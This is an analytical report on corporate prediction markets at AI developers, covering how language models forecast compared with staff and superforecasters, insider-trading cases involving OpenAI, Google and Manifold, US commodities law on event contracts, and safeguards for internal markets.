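To judge Anthropic's forecast, Redwood Research worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 and estimated that research engineers would have to be 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and 5 times by September. Anthropic was ahead of that schedule if the April survey was right, roughly on schedule if the true figure was half as large, and far behind if it was closer to METR's result.

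An internal market couldn't easily settle a contract on how much time AI saves engineers, because nobody observes how long they would have taken without it. A contract on the average answer in the next staff survey would be easy to settle, but traders would be forecasting their colleagues' opinions. A better contract would pay on the result of an experiment that randomly assigns similar tasks to engineers with and without AI.

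No fair comparison seems to exist between the accuracy of staff at AI developers and that of outsiders. It would need both groups to answer the same questions on the same dates. Epoch AI reports that 73% of the people in the 2025 survey said they had some experience in AI, but it doesn't give separate results for employees of AI developers. Anthropic's official forecast comes from its leaders, and its engineers may disagree. An internal market could show by how much, which might interest the board even before anyone knows who is right.

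### From PaLM 2 to today's machine forecasters

If few employees want to trade, a language model could trade too. Google's Gleangen market provided an early test of how well a model might do. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) compared the market's prices with the forecasts of PaLM 2, a Google language model whose training data ended in July 2022. It used prices from 1 August 2022 so that the staff and the model had about equally recent news. The main comparison covered 78 events still open on that date.

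One method tested was a simple prompt that described the event and asked for a probability. Others were techniques that help human forecasters, such as looking up how often similar events happen and averaging the answers of several invented personas.

| Forecaster | Brier score | On events that happened | On events that didn't | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff market | 0.133 | 0.259 | 0.090 | 0.175 |
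| PaLM 2, simple prompt | 0.122 | 0.341 | 0.050 | 0.196 |
| PaLM 2, with news headlines | 0.124 | 0.335 | 0.055 | 0.195 |
| PaLM 2, average of personas | 0.171 | 0.218 | 0.154 | 0.186 |
| PaLM 2, base rates | 0.156 | 0.455 | 0.053 | 0.254 |

The simple prompt narrowly beat the staff, but Pratt and colleagues doubted that PaLM 2 was the better forecaster. Most of the events didn't happen, and the model tended to give low probabilities to everything. When they asked it about each event and then about its opposite, the two probabilities added up to about 0.86 on average instead of 1. The staff did best when events that happened and events that didn't were given equal weight, as in the last column.

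That weighting is flawed too, because it rewards forecasters for giving higher probabilities than they believe. The scores imply that only about a quarter of the events happened, so each of those counts about three times as much as an event that didn't. A forecaster who believes an event has a 25% chance would get the best expected score by answering 50%. The model's lean towards "no" also can't explain its whole result, because answering 25% every time would have scored about 0.19. PaLM 2 could evidently tell likely events from unlikely ones. With only 78 events, the small gap between it and the staff could be chance.

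Models have improved a great deal since then. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests them on events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have seen the answers in training. Epoch AI explains that some of the questions come from prediction markets and others from databases of economic and political statistics. In October 2025, the best model had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records (lower is better). The median member of the public had fallen from 2nd place to 22nd in a year. A linear extrapolation had the models matching superforecasters around November 2026, with an uncertainty range of December 2025 to January 2028.

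Metaculus's professional forecasters, working as a team, also beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025. In May 2026, they still led every individual bot on Metaculus's running leaderboard. A bot that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, but only 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

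These results are less favourable to machines than Alexander's report, cited earlier, that specialised systems now equal or beat the best humans. Several such claims rest on old questions whose answers may have appeared in the model's search results. To be useful to a company, though, a machine need only beat the company's alternative, which is often a contract that nobody has traded for two weeks. A machine that forecasts about as well as an active amateur could do that.

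### Letting a machine trade with staff

The simplest way to use a machine forecast is as the market's opening price. Suppose a model estimates from public news about the developer that Model X has a 65% chance of shipping by 30 June. If the market opens at 0.50 with b at 100, an engineer who believes the chance is 85% can expect to make 27 points by moving the price to 0.85. If it opens at 0.65, she can expect to make about 10. The organiser no longer rewards her for what anyone could have learned from the news, and can use the points saved to raise b and reward her more for what only she knows.

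A machine could also make trades that aren't worth an employee's time. It could trade whenever the February contract costs more than the March one, which requires no opinion about the project. It could also correct small distortions, like those that lasted for weeks on Manifold, when the expected profit is too small to attract people. The more successful bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest spent about $1.40 per question on computing, compared with the roughly $5,600 per question estimated earlier for Google's first market.

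But a machine that trades too much could remove employees' information from the price. If the engineer moves the price to 0.85 and the machine returns it to 0.65 because it has found no public news, managers will never see what she knew. She could bet again and win more points from the machine, but few employees would keep doing so. The organiser should therefore limit the machine's budget and have it adjust its estimate towards the price after a human trade. Adding five more machines wouldn't help much if they all used the same articles.

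Machine forecasters may also base their forecasts partly on other markets. FutureSearch (2026), a machine forecast, gave OpenAI a 9% chance of releasing a "step change" model by the end of 2026, which would have to lead on most major benchmarks for at least four weeks. Its explanation cites the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra, statements by OpenAI and Anthropic, and Polymarket's contract on the next Astra model. This is a useful summary of public evidence, but a company that already watches Polymarket would learn less from it than the company might expect.

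These studies don't test how well a model would forecast with access to a developer's confidential documents. Pratt and colleagues removed five of Gleangen's nine categories because those categories concerned Google's internal affairs, which PaLM 2 had no information about. A model with access to test logs might detect a failure before most of the staff do, but it might also rely on an optimistic status report that an experienced engineer would ignore. Its trades, like any trader's, could reveal restricted results through the market price.

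Google could run this test on past questions. It would need a model whose training data ended before the outcomes, and it would have to limit the model to documents that existed on each forecast date. It could then compare the model's forecasts with Gleangen's prices on the same dates. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

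## Staff who bet on confidential information, and the rules against it

The organiser of a company's internal market hopes that an engineer who has seen Model X fail a safety test will bet against its release. The same bet on Polymarket would also make the price more accurate, but her employer has not agreed to her using its confidential information there. The company may dismiss her, and US prosecutors may charge her with fraud.

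### OpenAI's dismissal and the flagged wallets

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee over bets on prediction markets. According to the extract of that report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, a senior executive told staff that the person had used confidential company information on outside markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI didn't name the employee or say what the bets were about or how much money was involved.

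Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, under wallet addresses instead of names. The data company Unusual Whales searched these records for bets on OpenAI events since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades. Its criteria included account age, trading history and bet size. In the most striking cluster, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser.

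This is suspicious, but it isn't proof. The 13 wallets could belong to one person, and that person could have heard a rumour or copied somebody else's bet. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, the owner of another flagged wallet bet that he would return, and made over $16,000. The press was already reporting that investors wanted him back, so an outsider could easily have made the same bet.

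Even a good filter flags many innocent traders when insiders are rare. Suppose traders take 10,000 positions on OpenAI events and insiders hold 20 of them. A filter that catches 16 of the insider positions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will flag about 66 positions, only 24% of which are insider trades. A fair test would also count the new wallets that bet heavily on the wrong outcome, and Unusual Whales doesn't appear to have published that count.

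An employer can check who opened a document and when, and can question that person. OpenAI's dismissal of an employee is therefore much stronger evidence that one person traded on confidential information than the 77 flags are that dozens did.

### The charges against a Google engineer

On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer who lives in Switzerland. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind against an employee of a public company.

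The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that a Google employee used a confidential internal tool and then traded on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon. Between 15 October and 4 December 2025, the account risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million in profit. The bets were on Google's Year in Search, an annual list of top trending searches, and covered 25 outcomes, according to *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026). If nearly all of the bets won, the account paid an average of about 70 cents for each claim that returned a dollar.

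None of the charged trades is a bet on an AI model. Bug's Croatian article *Trgovanje povlaštenim informacijama* says the information concerned product launches, but the complaints are about search rankings. The charges don't cover any bets on the release dates of Google's Gemini models, even suspicious ones.

Other traders noticed the account before the government did. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*, Spagnuolo allegedly deleted the AlphaRaccoon username after people on Discord and X suggested that it belonged to a technology company insider. He also allegedly moved the money through a service that hides wallet addresses. The online speculation helped the government's investigation, according to the civil complaint that the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, filed the same day.

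Accounts differ on how closely Google guarded the data. According to the criminal complaint, as reported in Mint's *The Google engineer accused of risking it all*, Google restricts access to "only a limited number of employees." But Google told reporters that the tool was available to all its employees, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*. An internal market's prices could raise the same issue, since a company may treat them as secret while thousands of people can look them up.

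On 2 September, Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that he was gambling, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on his request by early December, and the allegations have not been proved at trial.

### A leak that paid in play money

Traders will also use confidential information when they can win almost no money. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed to sign it. On 20 May, a user who knew about the plan opened Manifold contracts on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

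Traders who didn't know about the plan soon pushed the May contract from 50% down to 10%. On 23 May, someone who had seen the text, the list of signatories and the release date told two other people, and all three bought "yes". The Center asked the user who had opened the contracts to delete them. He sold his shares and asked Manifold to take the contracts down, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect a secret. He then hid some of the comments, which made other users more curious.

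Several insiders agreed not to buy above 55% so that they could keep buying cheaply. Others filled the comments with jokes to make the trading look like a prank. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that insiders were involved, but the day before publication he put the chance of a May release at only 55%. He lost play money betting against it. On the morning of 30 May, a signatory waited until she saw the statement online before buying "yes", and her purchase moved the price from 59% to 92%.

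The price was therefore still 59% just before she bought, although several traders had known the date for about a week. Outsiders could still work out from the trading that a statement was coming. The Center's director objected that a leak could have come before the organisation had a press release ready.

In the market's first days, a bet worth about $3 was enough to make the price jump. Using points instead of cash in an internal market removes most of the financial temptation to bet on confidential information, but people still enjoy being right, and that was apparently enough to motivate them on Manifold.

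### Does insider trading improve public prices?

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, who told Axios in 2025 that he liked how the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market." The argument for this incentive is that if an OpenAI engineer knows a launch has slipped, her bet can warn customers who are planning around the old date, even if they don't know who she is.

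But people who bet against insiders lose money, so they will protect themselves if they can. Suppose a release contract stands at 0.50, a fifth of traders know the outcome, and the rest buy and sell at random. If the release is going to happen, 60 out of every 100 traders will buy, made up of the 20 insiders and half of the other 80. If it isn't, only 40 will buy. A purchase therefore raises the estimated chance of release to 60%, and a sale lowers it to 40%. Anyone posting offers has to sell at 0.60 and buy at 0.40 to break even, so an ordinary trader who buys pays 10 cents more than the contract is worth to her.

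Insiders improve the price in this example, since a single purchase moves it from 0.50 to 0.60, but they also make the market expensive for everyone else. If ordinary traders leave, the insiders have nobody to win money from, and the contract may stop trading.

Coplan's argument also assumes that insiders reveal what they know, but they earn more by hiding it while they buy, as the group on Manifold did. In the case of Gannon Van Dyke, a US soldier accused of betting on a secret military operation, the judge observed that publicising the operation would have destroyed the advantage that allegedly made his trades profitable (Legal 500, *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed*, 2026). A price that depends on insiders' trades is therefore likely to become accurate late, when customers have less time to use it.

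An employer loses control over its information when staff bet on it. The same ruling cites reports that foreign adversaries study prediction markets for signs of American operations, and a rival AI developer could watch contracts on release dates in the same way. Companies may respond by telling fewer employees about launch dates, which would make later internal forecasts less accurate.

A ban on staff betting is hardest to defend when a developer is hiding a serious security incident, because a bet could alert others. But if an engineer's bet moves a contract's price from 0.10 to 0.30, people watching the market learn only that somebody is more worried, and the engineer profits from keeping the details to herself. A report to a regulator would reveal much more.

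Most of these objections are weaker for an internal market. The employer has consented, the traders can lose only points, and the organiser's subsidy compensates them for facing better-informed colleagues. Keeping secrets is still a problem, because everyone who sees the price learns what only a few people knew before.

### The law in late 2026

US prosecutors rely mainly on section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act and on CFTC Rule 180.1, which implements it. The rule bans "any manipulative device, scheme, or artifice to defraud," as quoted by the law firm Gesmer. Its text doesn't mention prediction markets or employees. The CFTC applies the rule through the misappropriation theory, under which a person commits fraud by secretly using information for personal profit in breach of a duty of confidence to its owner.

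The theory covers trades that breach that duty, so trading on superior knowledge isn't automatically illegal. An outsider who works out OpenAI's launch date from job adverts and bets on it has deceived nobody, but an OpenAI engineer who bets on a date from a planning document has broken a promise to OpenAI, even if the person on the other side of the bet doesn't mind. In the Google case, the CFTC argues that Spagnuolo's employment created this duty, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Sues Engineer for Misappropriation of Data to Trade Event Contracts*.

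The rule applies only if the contract is a swap or another product covered by the Act. Van Dyke argued that bets on political events are not swaps. On 26 October 2026, the court refused to dismiss his case. It accepted that Rule 180.1 covers misappropriation, but left the swap question for trial because the answer depends on facts such as whether people could use the contracts to hedge a risk. A software firm that would lose sales if Model X were late could use a release contract to hedge against the delay, so such a contract may fit the definition of a swap more easily than a bet on trending celebrities.

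Wire fraud carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, compared with 10 for the commodities charge, but it requires that the information be property. An appeals court ruled in 2025 that confidential business information qualifies only if it has commercial value to the company. The launch date of a major model probably does, since rivals could time their own releases around it, but an internal forecast of attendance at a staff party may not.

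The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says* reports that Van Dyke's trial is due to start on 7 December. He denies the charges. A verdict would show how a jury sees such trades, but the case rests partly on provisions about government information that would not apply to an AI developer's product plans.

The CFTC has also been writing new rules. In March, it asked for comments on several topics, including inside information, in an advance notice in the Federal Register (2026). The notice describes prediction markets as "information aggregation vehicles", so the regulator accepts the main argument for having them. In June, the CFTC published a proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), about the types of contract that exchanges may list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction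 Markets* (2026). The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026) reports that a further proposal on 3 December would restrict misleading marketing.

The CFTC's final rule of 23 November on data reporting will probably matter more to employees who bet. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, says the rule begins to apply on 29 January 2027 and makes exchanges collect data on traders' identities. Some requirements start later, in July 2027 or about a year after publication, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*. Under the proposed version, exchanges would have collected each customer's occupation and employer and kept the records for at least five years after a contract ended, according to Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking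 for Prediction Markets*. With that information, an exchange could search for Google employees who trade contracts about Google. The records would not help it identify a trader who lies or uses a platform beyond the CFTC's reach.

Individual states may still treat the same contracts as gambling. Utah filed criminal charges against Kalshi and its two founders on 28 October, including 12 counts of promoting online gambling (Novak, 2026, *Trump's CTFC Steps in to Defend Kalshi as Utah Brings Criminal Charges*). The CFTC says federal law gives it authority over these markets, and the dispute could reach the Supreme Court.

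### What exchanges and employers forbid

Kalshi requires people to name their employer before they bet on contracts tied to sensitive company information, according to Bug. It also searches social media and employment records for links between suspicious traders and the events they bet on. Kalshi told ABC News that it opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) also reports that Kalshi checks traders' names against lists of paid campaign staff. There is no equivalent public list of an AI developer's employees, so Kalshi has to rely more on what traders disclose.

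Polymarket also says it bans insider trading, but its accounts don't require identification, according to Hively. Its trading record is public, so outsiders can spot a suspicious wallet. An employer investigating a leak would also want to know who owns the account, which Kalshi can find out for accounts on its own exchange.

Company policies vary in how much they prohibit. OpenAI forbids employees from using its confidential information for personal gain and explicitly mentions prediction markets. The software company SentinelOne has mentioned them in its compliance documents since March 2026, while Goldman Sachs relies on an existing ban on insider trading in any market. The investment manager Federated Hermes doesn't let employees have prediction market accounts. It can't easily check individual bets because most of these sites don't produce the statements that brokers send.

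OpenAI's rule lets staff bet on elections, but investigators have to show that a suspicious bet drew on confidential information. Federated Hermes needs to show only that an employee has an account. An AI developer could choose a rule between these two and forbid all bets on AI companies, models and benchmarks. If an employee bet on a rival's launch, investigators would then not have to prove that she used confidential information.

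The employer may also be liable. Legal 500 explains that the CFTC can bring a civil case against a company or executive that controlled the trader and failed to act in good faith, for example by supervising staff badly or ignoring warning signs. A developer that showed launch forecasts to its whole staff without any rule on outside bets would have a weak defense if an employee traded on those forecasts.

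### Applying the rules to an internal market

Gambling laws differ between countries and US states, but they usually apply to people who stake something of value on an uncertain event to win a prize. Google's traders used free points, so they risked no money of their own. Letting staff bet their own money, even small amounts, carries more legal risk. If the contracts are swaps, US law generally requires ordinary people to trade them on a registered exchange, and a company's internal website isn't one. Google ran into a similar problem when it lobbied the CFTC to let it open Prophit to the public.

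A publicly traded company also has to consider securities law. Suppose investors think Model X has a 90% chance of launching on time, and a delay would cut the share price by 8%. A failed test then moves the internal market's price from 0.90 to 0.40. The chance of a delay has risen by 50 percentage points, so the shares should be worth about 4% less. An employee who sees the internal price now has a good reason to sell her shares, even if she knows nothing about the test.

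The price in an internal market can be more sensitive information than any of the facts behind it. One engineer knows that a test failed, another knows that a supplier is late, and neither may realise that the launch is in danger. The market combines what they know into a number that anyone can understand. The company's lawyers should therefore treat the market price for a major launch like an unpublished sales figure and bar people who can see it from trading the company's shares. Privately owned developers have a similar problem, because their launches can move the shares of listed partners and investors.

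Employees could also use the internal price to bet on a public market. Suppose on-time release trades at 0.40 internally and 0.78 on Polymarket. An employee who trusts the internal price can buy "no" on Polymarket for 0.22. If her purchase doesn't move the price, $1,000 buys about 4,545 claims, with an expected profit of around $1,700. The safety tester in the earlier example expected to make only about 22 points by correcting the internal market. Many contracts on AI models are so thinly traded that a $1,000 bet would move the price a long way, which would limit her profit but make the leak easier for others to see.

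If she corrects the internal price first, colleagues may copy her trade on Polymarket and leave her less to gain there. She does better to bet on Polymarket first and keep quiet at work until she has finished, so the internal market gets her information late or never. Outside bets also increase the rewards for sabotage, and a spending limit on the internal market can't cap those extra rewards. The CFTC has also acted against this kind of conflict. Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* describes its case against Santos, a former congressman, over a contract whose outcome he could influence.

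### Safeguards and their cost in information

| Safeguard | Main benefit | What the forecast loses |
|---|---|---|
| Show prices only to the managers who need them | Fewer people can leak the forecast | Traders can't learn from each other's bets |
| Show most staff a delayed or rounded price | A leak reveals less | Traders correct errors more slowly |
| Bar contracts on the most sensitive subjects | The market creates no new secret about them | Often the forecasts that managers most need |
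| Forbid outside bets on AI | Staff have less reason to exploit prices | Very little |
| Log trades and who views each price | Investigators can trace a leak | Some pessimists may stop trading |

Limiting who sees the price can greatly reduce the risk of a leak. If each viewer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 63% with 1,000 viewers and 3% with 30. But traders in an ordinary market have to see the price to trade, so a company that wants to hide it must collect sealed forecasts and combine them itself, much as in the private betting rounds that Cummings and colleagues designed.

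This would weaken one of a market's main advantages, because traders couldn't build on each other's evidence. As with a poll, the organiser would have to guess how much of that evidence overlaps.

A rounded price may be a better compromise. The planners of Model X's launch event need to know only whether the chance of an on-time release is above or below 0.80. The organiser could show them "above" or "below" each Monday, while the traders see the exact price. The whole planning team would still learn from a switch to "below" that the launch is at greater risk of delay. Rounding to the nearest ten points would be less useful to them, because a reported 0.80 could be anything from 0.75 to 0.85.

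Barring sensitive questions is the most reliable protection, but it also sacrifices the most forecasts. An AI developer that kept all its secret projects out of the market might be left with contracts on office moves and minor features. It could instead limit contracts on secret projects to people who already have access to the test results, but there may be too few of them to make a market worthwhile, as in the Waymo example.

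A ban on outside bets would do almost no harm to the internal market, so a developer should probably start with one. Some enthusiastic forecasters may resent losing a hobby, especially under a rule as strict as Federated Hermes's. If the ban covered only AI contracts, they could keep betting on elections and sport.

Logs are harder to design because they protect the company's secrets by recording who made each trade, which gives pessimists another reason to stay quiet. The company could restrict the log to its legal team, with a written rule that they may open it only to investigate a leak or suspected sabotage, and never to assess anyone's performance. Staff would have to believe that the rule will hold even when an executive is angry about a low price.

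A log of who viewed the market is also limited as evidence. Suppose the internal price of a contract on Model X launching on time falls at noon, 40 people look at it in the next hour, and a new Polymarket wallet then bets on a delay. The log narrows the search to those 40 people only if the bettor learned of the problem from the market, and they may have heard about the failed test in the canteen instead.
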